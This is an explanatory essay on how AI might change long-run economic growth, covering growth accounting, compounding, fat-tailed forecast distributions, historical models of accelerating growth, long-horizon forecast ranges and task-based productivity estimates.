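# AI, long-run economic growth and fat-tailed forecasts

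## Growth rates, income levels and fat-tailed forecasts

Economists disagree widely about how much artificial intelligence (AI) will change long-run economic growth. Income per person in the United States has risen by roughly 2 percent a year for well over a century. Some economists and AI developers expect AI to multiply that rate several times, because machines able to do most human work, including research, would end the shortage of labour that limits output. Others expect a modest gain spread over decades, because firms adopt new technology slowly and the tasks machines cannot do would limit the gains from the rest. *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) compares predictions ranging from an extra tenth of a percentage point a year to total growth above 20 percent.

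A forecaster who takes both camps seriously cannot just average their forecasts. The claim is that AI raises the whole range of likely growth and also makes both an unprecedented boom and a severe loss more likely. In December 2025, the economist El-Erian (2025) made a short-run version of this claim in *Beware of Central Economic Forecasts for 2026*. He gave the central forecast for the US economy, fairly strong growth driven by investment in AI, no better than even odds of coming true. He considered two alternatives about equally likely. In one, firms adopt AI and robotics faster than expected and productivity jumps, producing a boom. In the other, there is a bout of financial and political turmoil, with a spike in government bond yields among the possible triggers.

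AI could contribute to either outcome in that forecast, since the investment that could produce the boom also needs financing from a strained bond market. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) describes the same two possibilities: the largest technology companies have bet about $1 trillion on AI, and productivity may have to nearly triple to keep the bet from becoming the largest misallocation of capital in history.

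Rapid progress in AI has made its effect on economic growth a pressing question but does not settle it. By late 2026 AI systems work as agents, programs that carry out long chains of steps with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) cite that result as a sign that the predicted explosion in capabilities is already under way, but they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the economist Charles Jones similarly believes that AI will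 probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era but will add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

### Output, productivity and TFP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a year. Real GDP is adjusted for inflation, so a rise means more output. Dividing real GDP by the population gives GDP per person, the usual measure of average income, and dividing it by hours worked gives labour productivity. These two measures can change at different rates. If AI let people produce the same goods in half the hours, and they used the time saved for leisure, labour productivity would double while GDP per person stayed the same.

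Labour productivity can rise because workers have more equipment or because the economy uses its workers and equipment better. Total factor productivity (TFP) isolates the second source. It is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and economists usually define it through a production function such as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, α is capital's share of income (about a third in many textbook examples) and A is TFP. In growth rates the equation becomes, approximately,

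growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1−α) × growth of L.

Suppose that capital grows by 2 percent a year, hours worked by 0.5 percent and TFP by 1 percent. With α at one third, capital contributes 0.67 points, labour 0.33 points and TFP the remaining 1 point, for total growth of 2 percent. Labour productivity grows by 1.5 percent. Statisticians don't observe TFP directly but compute it as the growth left after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour, so any error in measuring those contributions also causes an error in TFP.

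Such errors matter for AI because a boom in data centres raises K, and the spending on it raises GDP, before any firm has become more efficient. *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, argues that official figures can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they count this enormous spending, and understate its wider effect on productivity. For instance, companies often book the cost of training a model as a running expense, so the accounts never record the model as an asset.

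### What compounding does to a growth rate

An economy that grows at rate g for t years ends up (1+g)^t times its original size. People have poor intuition for this kind of compounding. Moll and Imas advise forecasters to start with the income level by asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then work out the growth rate that the answer implies.

| Growth per year | Size after 15 years (today = 1) | Size after 30 years | Years to double |
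|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 | 1.8 | 35 |
| 4.7% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 15 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 17 | 7.3 |
| 16.6% | 10 | 100 | 4.5 |

Incomes double in 15 years with annual growth of only 4.7 percent, though forecasting such a rise may seem bold. Annual growth of 16.6 percent, which sounds like a good year in a fast-developing country, means a tenfold rise in 15 years and a hundredfold rise in 30. Raising growth from 10 to 16.6 percent makes the economy nearly six times as large after 30 years, even though the step looks smaller than the one from 2 to 10 percent.

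Assuming a constant growth rate also makes the forecast look easier to meet, because growth cannot jump overnight. If the economy grows at 2 percent for the first five years, it must grow at 6.1 percent for the next ten to double in 15 years. Moll and Imas draw attention to this arithmetic because a slow start makes any target harder to reach. A few ordinary years do not rule out a later boom, but they raise the growth rate needed to reach the target.

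### Level effects and growth effects

Two forecasters can agree about the next ten years and still disagree about AI's long-run effect on output. If an economy would have grown at 2 percent a year without AI, and AI leaves output 10 percent higher after a decade, growth during that decade averages just under 3 percent. If growth then returns to 2 percent, AI has had a level effect, and output stays 10 percent above the old path permanently. If growth stays just under 3 percent, AI has had a growth effect, and the gap widens to 33 percent after 30 years and 61 percent after 50.

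The figures in the two cases are identical for the first ten years. Forecasters therefore could not tell from a decade of faster growth, even perfectly measured, which kind of change had taken place, so they have to rely on a theory of why growth sped up.

Robert Solow's growth model is the standard theory of a level effect. In it, saving builds up capital, and each further unit of capital adds less to output than the one before. Mankiw's textbook explains that a country that begins to save more in this model grows rapidly for a time, then slows as it approaches a new, higher steady state. In other models, saving more raises the growth rate permanently. *Two Perspectives on Growth and Taxes* (Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, 1994) contrasts Solow's model, in which a change in tax rates affects the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, with a model based on Frank Knight's ideas,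 in which tax policy helps determine the growth rate itself. Much of the dispute over AI is similar. Economists who share an estimate of AI's effect on a given task can still reach very different forecasts, because their models differ on whether one gain leads to further gains.

A growth effect, as defined here, is milder than explosive growth because the growth rate rises once and then holds steady instead of continuing to rise.

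### Median, mean and spread

The Lowy Institute's *Economic forecasts have never been more prominent or less reliable* distinguishes point forecasts, conditional forecasts and scenarios. A point forecast is a single number. A conditional forecast gives the outcome to expect if certain policies or conditions hold. Scenarios map out a set of plausible futures, and forecasters may use them when they doubt that they can know even the probabilities. A forecast distribution is more demanding than any of these because it assigns a probability to every possible outcome.

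The median of a probability distribution is the outcome with half the probability on each side. The mean is the average of all outcomes, weighted by probability. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Skew measures lopsidedness, and a distribution skews to the right when its long side lies above the centre.

The median and mean of a forecast can differ widely, as a deliberately simple example shows. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 90 percent chance to growth of 2 percent a year for the next 30 years, and a 10 percent chance to growth of 10 percent a year. Median growth is 2 percent and mean growth is 2.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points and a strong skew to the right. The gap is much larger for income levels. After 30 years, median income is 1.8 times today's, while mean income is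 3.4 times today's, and the unlikely boom accounts for more than half of that mean. Steady growth of 4.1 percent a year would produce the same mean income. The growth forecast could therefore be reported as 2, 2.8 or 4.1 percent, depending on whether it refers to median growth, mean growth or the growth rate implied by mean income.

Mean income is also insensitive to the lower tail of a forecast, even though those outcomes would matter greatly to the people living through them. If the forecaster moves five percentage points of probability from ordinary growth to a disaster that leaves output at half of today's level, mean income falls by only 2 percent, from about 3.4 to 3.3 times today's. The change is small because output can fall by at most 100 percent, while its possible gains have no such limit.

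### What makes a tail fat

Informally, a forecast has fat tails if extreme outcomes are more likely than one would expect. Formally, a distribution has a fat upper tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than exponentially as x grows, meaning that e^(λx) × P(X > x) increases without limit for every positive λ. The lower tail is fat if the same is true with P(X < −x) in place of P(X > x).

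The leading example is a power law, also called a Pareto tail, in which the chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x^k. If k is 3, each doubling of x divides that chance by eight. If growth has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding 10 percent, it has a 1 in 800 chance of exceeding 20 percent and a 1 in 6,400 chance of exceeding 40 percent. An exponential tail with the same probabilities at 10 and 20 percent divides the chance by eight for every additional ten percentage points, so the chance of exceeding 40 percent is only 1 in 51,200. The tail of a normal distribution, or bell curve, falls even faster.

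Specialists define "fat tail" differently. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, remarked that the term has no generally accepted definition. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, reserve "fat" for tails that eventually behave like a power law, and call a tail "heavy" if it falls more slowly than an exponential but faster than a power law. The book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) draws the main line between thin and fat tails at exponential decay, with fat tails falling more slowly, and treats power laws as the true fat tails.

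Whether the lognormal distribution counts as fat-tailed is disputed, and the question matters for growth forecasts. A variable is lognormal when its logarithm is normal. If a forecaster's uncertainty about average growth over 30 years is normally distributed (with growth measured as the change in the logarithm of income), then the forecast for income itself is lognormal. Compounding turns a thin tail in growth rates into a heavier one in income levels. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) classes the lognormal as heavy-tailed but not fat-tailed, and adds that a very wide lognormal resembles a power law whose exponent rises slowly. A claim that "growth" has fat tails therefore needs to specify whether it refers to growth rates or income levels.

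Power-law tails have two properties that make ordinary forecasting habits unreliable. First, as a threshold rises, the average of the outcomes above it lies further past it, so new records can exceed old ones by wide margins. With k equal to 3, cases of growth above 10 percent would average 15 percent, and cases above 20 percent would average 30. Conte and Kelly contrast sprint records, which athletes break by small margins, with hurricane damage. Katrina's normalised cost exceeded the next most damaging storm's by 10 percent, and that storm's exceeded the third's by 44 percent. Second, the variance is infinite if k is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite if k is 1 or less, though the median always exists.

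The Student-t distribution gives a convenient measure of the difference from a bell curve. *Student distribution* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics defines it as a standard normal variable divided by an independent random quantity that resembles a noisy estimate of spread. Its "degrees of freedom" govern how noisy that quantity is, and with three of them the tails follow a power law with k equal to 3. Its variance is then also 3, so a fair comparison has to shrink it by the square root of 3 to match a standard normal. After that adjustment, the chance of an outcome more than k standard deviations above the mean (k here being a distance and no longer the exponent) is

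(1/π) × [arctan(1/k) − k/(1+k²)].

Under the Student-t distribution, the chance of a result at least five standard deviations above the mean is 0.16 percent, or 1 in 617. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) puts the chance under a normal distribution at about 1 in 3.5 million. If yearly growth averaged 2 percent with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, 12 percent growth would be a five-standard-deviation event. A forecaster using the normal distribution would expect growth that high about once in 3.5 million years, while one using the Student-t distribution would expect it about once every 600 years.

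However, a high chance of a five-standard-deviation event does not prove that a tail is fat. *Outliers and The Ostensibly Heavy Tails* (2018) demonstrates this with 5,000 simulated observations from a mixture of two normal distributions with the same centre. About 95 percent of the weight is on a narrow bell curve, and the rest is on one ten times as wide. The histogram seems to have heavy tails, but far enough out the mixture thins as fast as the wider bell curve. Comparing the mixture's tail probabilities with those of the other two distributions, at equal variance, shows where it stops resembling a fat-tailed distribution.

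| Standard deviations above the mean | Normal | Mixture of two normals | Student-t, three degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 61 | 1 in 49 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 83 | 1 in 144 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 178 | 1 in 617 |
| 10 | 1 in 10^23 | 1 in 3,070 | 1 in 4,770 |
| 20 | 1 in 10^88 | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 37,800 |

At two standard deviations, the normal distribution gives the highest odds of the three. At five and ten, the mixture gives higher odds than the Student-t, despite having a thin tail. The Student-t, with its power-law tail, gives clearly higher odds only at twenty. The standard deviation is a misleading unit for this comparison because extremes inflate it. Cook (2021), in *50 sigma events for t distributions*, found that a fifty-standard-deviation event is less likely under a Student-t with 2.001 degrees of freedom than under a Student-t with three,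 even though the first has a fatter tail.

A planner has reason to care which of these shapes is right. With a mixture, it is enough to know how probable the unusual regime is and how widely outcomes vary within it, because outcomes far beyond that regime are negligible. With a power law, there is no point beyond which outcomes become negligible. Yet evidence from the middle of a distribution is little help in telling which shape applies. For example, in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fitted a normal and a Pareto curve to the same two facts about the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide: a median of 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of 10°C or more is 1.4 percent under the Pareto curve and 7 in 10 million under the normal curve.

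Public discussion of AI and growth seldom distinguishes between these shapes. El-Erian begins his column with "fat tails" and ends by calling the distribution multi-modal, meaning that it has several peaks. The second description fits better because, if the three futures cover every possibility, the two outer ones share at least half the probability, or about a quarter each, and an event with a one in four chance is too likely to be in the tail. The column gives no growth rates for the three futures and no estimate of how fast the odds shrink beyond the productivity boom. El-Erian's practical warning holds under either description: a government that prepares only for the central case will be unprepared at least half the time. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Top economist Mohamed El-Erian warns the AI bubble will ‘end in tears’*, reported the same advice a month earlier, when El-Erian urged policymakers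 to stop assuming a bell curve.

The crude forecast of 2 or 10 percent growth shows the same confusion more clearly. It is wide, skewed and two-peaked, but it has no fat tail because it assigns no probability to growth above 10 percent. Conte and Kelly note that a bounded distribution cannot have a fat tail, so by the strict definition any physical ceiling on output would rule out a fat upper tail for every growth forecast. They add that a sufficiently distant bound makes little practical difference. The most important part of a 30-year forecast is the probabilities it assigns to growth rates between 5 percent and whatever the ceiling may be, and no rich economy has grown that fast for 30 years.

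## What past growth and past forecasts show

How likely growth above 5 percent seems depends heavily on which period of history a forecaster uses as a guide. Income per person in the United States has grown at nearly the same rate for about 150 years, through one major invention after another, so a forecaster who studies only that period will find a lasting acceleration hard to believe. But the growth rate of the world economy has risen enormously over the past 10,000 years, and a forecaster who studies that longer record will wonder why growth stopped accelerating.

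### The steady 2 percent

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones plots US income per person since about 1880. A line that rises by 2.0 percent a year follows the data closely through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones. Growth at that rate makes people nearly 18 times as rich in 145 years.

The rate looks less constant over shorter periods. In *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (2019), Müller, Stock and Watson report that US income per person grew by 1.4 percent a year from 1901 to 1930, 2.2 percent from 1931 to 1960, 2.5 percent from 1961 to 1990 and 1.5 percent from 1991 to 2017. Income more than doubles in 30 years at 2.5 percent, but rises by about half at 1.4 percent. A forecast that AI will add one percentage point to growth for a generation is therefore close to past experience, while a forecast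 of 5 percent growth is twice the highest of these rates.

Jones uses the record to support a "business as usual" scenario, in which AI, like 150 years of earlier automation, does not speed up growth. Growth might have slowed without the earlier inventions, and AI might be the next to keep it at 2 percent for a while longer. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible. Bottlenecks could also explain the steady growth, if the tasks that machines cannot do limit the gain from each invention.

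Some economists doubt that constant percentage growth is the right baseline. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares two statistical models of TFP across countries and periods: an exponential model, in which TFP grows by a constant percentage, and an additive model, in which it grows by a constant amount. In the additive model, a gain of one unit a year is 1 percent growth when TFP is 100 but only half a percent when it is 200. The data favoured the additive model even when the economists initially gave it low odds. If they are right, the productivity growth rate will tend to fall unless something new enlarges the yearly gains, so AI would have to enlarge them just to keep the rate where it is.

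### Decades between invention and measured gains

Thomas Edison's company opened its Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David wrote in 1990 that electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and that electric light had reached only 3 percent of homes. Both shares reached half roughly two decades later. Productivity growth in manufacturing was about five percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and David attributed around half of that acceleration to electric motors.

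The delay came largely from the design of factories. At first, owners used a large electric motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the floor to suit the flow of work. That often required a new building, and few owners would scrap a factory that still made money.

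Computers followed a similar course. Intel began to sell the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, but US labour productivity grew by only about 1.5 percent a year from the mid-1970s to 1995. Growth then rose to nearly 3 percent a year until 2004. After that it fell to 1.3 percent, as the economist Kundan Kishor notes in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* Nine years of growth at 3 percent instead of 1.5 percent leave productivity about 14 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. The computer boom therefore raised the level of productivity without a lasting increase in its growth rate, and the gain was fairly small compared with those that some AI developers forecast.

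Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Such lags weaken the argument that AI's effect will stay small because its measured gains so far are small, since the gains from electricity were also small 15 years after the Pearl Street power station opened. The lags count equally against forecasts of a boom within a few years. AI might spread faster if it can take over the work of reorganising firms, which caused much of the earlier delay, but neither precedent can show whether it will. Jones still believes that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

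### Growth rates over thousands of years

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998, with revisions up to 2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to about two million years of world output. His data came from the economist Brad De Long, who had combined modern output statistics with older estimates of population. Hanson adjusted the prehistoric figures to match newer population estimates.

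One version of the curve combines three growth modes (hunting, farming and industry), each with a constant growth rate. Further parameters measure how easily one mode replaces another. By these estimates, farming substituted for hunting, while industry complemented farming, which made the Industrial Revolution the smoother transition. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson concluded that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with output doubling in days rather than years.

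World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so a hundredfold speed-up in growth would cut the doubling time to about ten weeks. An activity that began at one millionth of the world economy and grew at that rate would match all the rest in about four years. Output statistics would therefore give very little warning of such a new mode of growth.

The projection rests on only two transitions, too few to show how much the timing or the size of the jump can vary. It also depends on whether one measures the interval between transitions in years or in output growth. Two accelerations in 10,000 years imply about a 0.6 percent chance that another will begin in any given 30 years. But in Hanson's data a new growth mode appears after output has grown a few hundredfold, and output has already grown roughly a hundredfold since 1800. By that measure, the next transition could be only a few doublings away.

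Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, replaced the separate modes with a single rule, under which a larger economy grows faster. In its simplest form the rule is

growth rate of y = s × y^B

where y is world output, s is a constant and B measures the effect of scale. If B is zero, growth is constant. If B is positive, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so successive doublings take less and less time and output becomes infinite at a finite date. The time remaining is 1 divided by B times the current growth rate.

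Economists usually explain a positive B by pointing out that any number of people can use an idea at once. A larger economy supports more people and more research, and the resulting ideas raise output further. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same equation to 2,000 years of world population and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. By 2020, when Roodman's paper appeared, world population was growing by only about 1 percent a year.

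Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, added random shocks at every moment to a model of economic growth. Recorded history is then one of many paths the world could have taken. On another path, an epidemic might have delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. Because growth depends on the size of the economy, early shocks have large later effects and typically fatten the upper tail of the forecast for output.

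Using estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE, Roodman found a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. The model fits the historical data very closely, with most observations falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. Starting from 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047, and the probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

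Roodman treats this result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Output could rise greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if economic activity destroys natural resources it depends on. He does not take the result literally, since infinite output would break the laws of physics.

The 2047 date also fits recent growth badly. Without the random shocks, the equation produces an explosion in 2047 only if growth in 2019 was about 6.5 percent. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which works out to only 3.7 percent a year. Starting from 3.7 percent, the equation puts the explosion in the late 2060s, and the date keeps moving later for as long as growth fails to rise.

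Roodman's theoretical argument does not depend on the date. Standard growth models produce steady growth because economists assume that some input, such as population or technology, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. If output instead feeds back into every input, steady positive growth almost never occurs. Two of Roodman's simulations started with population at 1 and the other inputs at either 0.03107 or 0.03117. The economy with the lower value sank into permanent poverty, while the other stagnated for a long time and then exploded around 1800.

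Diminishing returns to research do not necessarily prevent explosive growth. One parameter in Roodman's model measures how past discoveries affect the productivity of further research. Negative values mean that each discovery makes the next one harder. With the other parameters at Roodman's illustrative values, this parameter would have to fall to −9 before stagnation could become stable. US data for 1930 to 2015 suggest a value of about −3.

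### Objections to extrapolating the acceleration

Nobody measured world output in ancient times, so the early part of De Long's series relies on population estimates. The economist Michael Kremer, who tested a similar model in 1993, used only population data and mostly assumed that income per person stayed at subsistence level. The evidence that growth accelerated over thousands of years is therefore mainly evidence that population growth accelerated.

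Better data would probably not overturn the finding that growth has accelerated, because if world output had doubled every 20 years for long in the distant past, it would be far higher than it is today. But better data could change the estimated shape of the growth curve. Hanson's three modes and Roodman's smooth acceleration both fit the rough figures available, but they give different forecasts. Hanson's model implies that growth would jump suddenly when a new mode began, while Roodman's implies that growth should already be faster than it is.

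Falling birth rates raise a more serious objection. For most of history, extra output allowed more people to survive, and more people produced more ideas. That link broke as countries grew rich. World fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, and US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. A reader commenting on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's shorter account of the work, argues that Kremer's model fitted the data until a couple of centuries ago and then failed, as models of early growth tend to do.

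Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, used the same break to reconcile the two records. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, he favoured models in which new ideas become harder to find. In these models, income grows exponentially only if population does too, so it's unsurprising that growth has not risen since 1880. But if more output also leads to more people, the same models produce accelerating growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), he concluded that this theory, together with the fall in birth rates, can explain both the ancient acceleration and steady modern growth.

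The explanation is incomplete, since US income per person kept growing at nearly 2 percent while population growth fell by three quarters. Still, it implies that for growth to accelerate again, higher output would have to increase the supply of workers and researchers, as it did before birth rates fell. AI could restore that link if firms could build machines that substitute for people in nearly all work. We can learn from history what happened when the link existed, but not whether machines can restore it.

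### Statistical ranges for the next century

Economists who make long forecasts for climate policy and pensions have mostly relied on the modern record. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) combined a survey of experts with a "low-frequency" statistical model, which ignores booms and recessions and measures slow movements in growth. ScienceBlog's *We may be underestimating future economic growth, and its potential climate effects* reports that 16 economists took part and that the forecasts covered the world, the United States, China and three income groups. Experts can allow for new trends that have not yet affected the data.

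For 2010 to 2100, Christensen and colleagues put median growth in world income per person at 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Both methods showed much more uncertainty than the climate studies of the time assumed. After 90 years, people would be about 2.5 times as rich if growth were one standard deviation below the median, and 17 times as rich if it were one above. Even so, if the distribution is a bell curve, the chance of average growth above 5 percent is about 1 in 240.

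Müller, Stock and Watson used data on 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. In their model, all countries share a growth trend, which follows the rich countries in the historical data, and each country can drift slowly towards or away from it. The trend's growth rate can stray from its long-run average for decades but tends to return to it. The published version, *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (2022), stresses how wide the uncertainty remains even with a century of data on many countries.

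NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* summarises a third set of estimates, by Lunsford and West. Their median forecast is 1.5 percent growth in both US GDP and US labour productivity.

| Study | What it forecasts | Range with about a two-thirds chance, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues | World income per person, 2010–2100 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Müller and colleagues | World income per person, next 100 years | 1.1 to 3.0 |
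| Müller and colleagues | US income per person, next 50 years | 0.6 to 2.7 |
| Lunsford and West | US GDP | 0.7 to 2.3 |
| Lunsford and West | US labour productivity | 1.0 to 2.0 |

The range for Christensen and colleagues assumes a bell curve; the other studies give theirs directly.

Such ranges have a mixed record. Lunsford and West (2023) tested forecasts from several models on past data. At 10 and 25 years ahead, the ranges from some models contained the outcome about as often as they should, but at 50 years no model's ranges did. Müller and colleagues ran their model as if the year were 1977, 1987 or 1997. The 1977 forecasts were too optimistic about how individual countries would do relative to the common trend, and about half of the countries ended up in the lowest quarter of their predicted range. The forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did reasonably well.

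All these tests took place within the industrial era, however, so they don't show how well the methods work when one era gives way to another. Modern data also leave unclear how much trend growth varies within the era. In the model of Müller and colleagues, a single parameter controls that variation, and 118 years of data barely changed the values they had initially assumed for it. The width of their forecast therefore depends partly on their own judgement. When they shifted the assumption towards half as much variation, the two-thirds range for the common trend over 100 years narrowed from 0.9–2.7 percent to 1.3–2.6 percent. Shifting it towards 50 percent more variation widened the range to 0.5–2.9 percent.

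Judgement matters even more in the tails. Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021), in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, used the same model for climate policy and found that a few of its simulations had average growth above 5 percent until 2300, which would raise average income above $10 billion a person. They attributed such extremes to the model's mathematical assumptions, not to the historical data, and consulted Stock on how to limit them. For each forecast length, they capped growth at the higher of 5.1 percent and the fastest rate any country had sustained for that long. The 5.1 percent came from their survey of ten growth economists in 2019 and 2020.

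The highest average growth over 50 years is 7.0 percent a year, in Equatorial Guinea between 1958 and 2008. No country in the data averaged more than 3 percent over a century. The ceiling changed fewer than 1 percent of the simulations in the upper tail and is sensible for ordinary climate forecasts. But a ceiling based only on past records and set in 1750, before the Industrial Revolution, would have ruled out the next two centuries of British and American growth.

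A model fitted to data since 1900 can forecast growth if the forces behind modern growth persist. In that case, growth of 0.5 to 3 percent is likely and sustained growth of 10 percent is hardly possible. The model cannot estimate the probability that those forces will change, because its data contain no such change. Roodman's data, which start in 10,000 BCE, do include one, but his model assumes that growth rises with output, so it cannot account for the fall in birth rates. The choice of starting date affects the forecast far more than any later calculation, and no statistical test within either model can justify that choice.

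### How forecasters saw past productivity turns

Professional forecasters can use information that a statistical model lacks, such as news of an invention. Since the early 1990s, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has asked them in its Survey of Professional Forecasters how fast US productivity will grow over the next ten years. In May 2026 Kishor compared their median answers with actual growth.

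From 1992 to 1998, the median forecast for productivity growth stayed at 1.5 percent a year, but actual growth over the following decade was between 2.1 and 2.7 percent. Forecasters did not raise their expectations until 2000, about five years after the boom began. The median forecast had reached 2.5 percent by 2004, just as the boom was ending, and growth then fell to 1.3 percent. Forecasters had extrapolated the recent past, so they missed both the boom and the slowdown, by up to 1.2 percentage points in each direction.

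Much of the early error came from faulty data. In February 1997, official figures showed average productivity growth of only 0.7 percent over the previous ten years, so a forecast of 1.5 percent was bold at the time. Statisticians first estimated 1996 productivity growth at 0.8 percent. Years of revisions, which included new data on hours worked and a decision to count software as investment, raised that estimate to 2.7 percent. The Congressional Budget Office raised its ten-year forecast from 1.15 percent in 1997 to 2.7 percent in 2001.

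Forecasters have been similarly slow to respond to AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in February 2023 the forecasters lowered their ten-year forecast for productivity growth to 1.3 percent a year. The forecast began to rise a year later and reached 1.8 percent in early 2026. If the higher figure is right, productivity after ten years will be about 5 percent higher than it would be with 1.3 percent growth. The half-point revision is smaller than forecasters' errors at the start and end of the computer boom.

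Other answers in the survey also suggest modest change. Forecasters raised their expected long-run real interest rate, the rate after inflation, from about 1.0 to 1.7 percent over the same period. Theory links higher productivity growth to higher real interest rates, although forecasts of the two moved in opposite directions before 2010. Expected inflation has stayed between 2.2 and 2.5 percent since the mid-1990s, regardless of forecasters' views on productivity.

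The same group was too optimistic in 2004, so the experience of the 1990s doesn't show that 1.8 percent must be too low. The median also doesn't show how much probability each forecaster gives to a boom. Official statistics may again be slow to register a turn. Kishor warns that the delay could be longer than in the 1990s if AI's first gains come in services, where output is especially hard to measure.

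## Estimates built from tasks and current economic data

Most of the modest forecasts of AI's effect on growth start from work that AI can already do. Economists take the share of time that AI saved on particular tasks in experiments and multiply it by their estimate of how much of the economy consists of similar work. Their results range from just under 0.1 to just over 1 percentage point of extra total factor productivity (TFP) growth a year for about a decade.

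### From savings on a task to TFP

The calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under the theorem, when an activity becomes slightly cheaper, TFP in the whole economy rises by the percentage saving multiplied by that activity's share of GDP. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of GDP and new software cuts its cost by 10 percent. The economy can then produce everything it produced before with 0.2 percent fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.2 percent. The theorem holds for small changes in an economy where prices reflect costs. It is useful because forecasters do not have to model how thousands of firms buy from and sell to each other.

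Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI with four inputs:

TFP gain = share of GDP from exposed tasks × share of those tasks worth automating × labour cost saving × labour's share of the cost

A task is "exposed" if AI could do most of it or greatly speed it up. The second input is needed because AI may be able to do a task but still cost more than a worker. The fourth input converts labour savings into total cost savings, since most tasks also need equipment and buildings.

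Acemoglu estimated that 20 percent of GDP comes from tasks exposed to AI and that 23 percent of those tasks are worth automating. He also estimated that AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of the automated tasks, and that labour accounts for 53.5 percent of their total cost. AI would therefore affect tasks that make up 4.6 percent of GDP (0.20 × 0.23) and cut their cost by 14.4 percent (0.27 × 0.535). Multiplying the two gives a 0.66 percent gain in total factor productivity over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

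*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses the same formula with inputs of 60, 50, 40 and 57 percent. Multiplying the first two gives the share of GDP that AI affects, 30 percent, and multiplying the last two gives the cost reduction for that work, 22.8 percent. The paper therefore estimates that TFP rises by 6.8 percent in ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year.

### Why the two estimates differ tenfold

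The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the two groups of inputs side by side. The last column below shows how replacing a single input with Aghion and Bunel's changes Acemoglu's ten-year gain of 0.66 percent.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year gain with this input replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
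| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| All four | | | 10.3 | 6.8% |

Exposure accounts for nearly half of the gap between the two forecasts, and the share worth automating accounts for another third, when the four ratios are measured in logarithms so that their contributions add up. The forecasts therefore differ mainly in how much work AI will affect, and much less in how much it will help with that work.

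The exposure figures come from different ways of rating jobs. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who judged task by task whether a language model could cut the time required. Aghion and Bunel preferred a study that rated jobs by the abilities they require and found about 60 percent of US work exposed. That study did not weight the work by its value, so they had to assume that the exposed share of GDP is similar.

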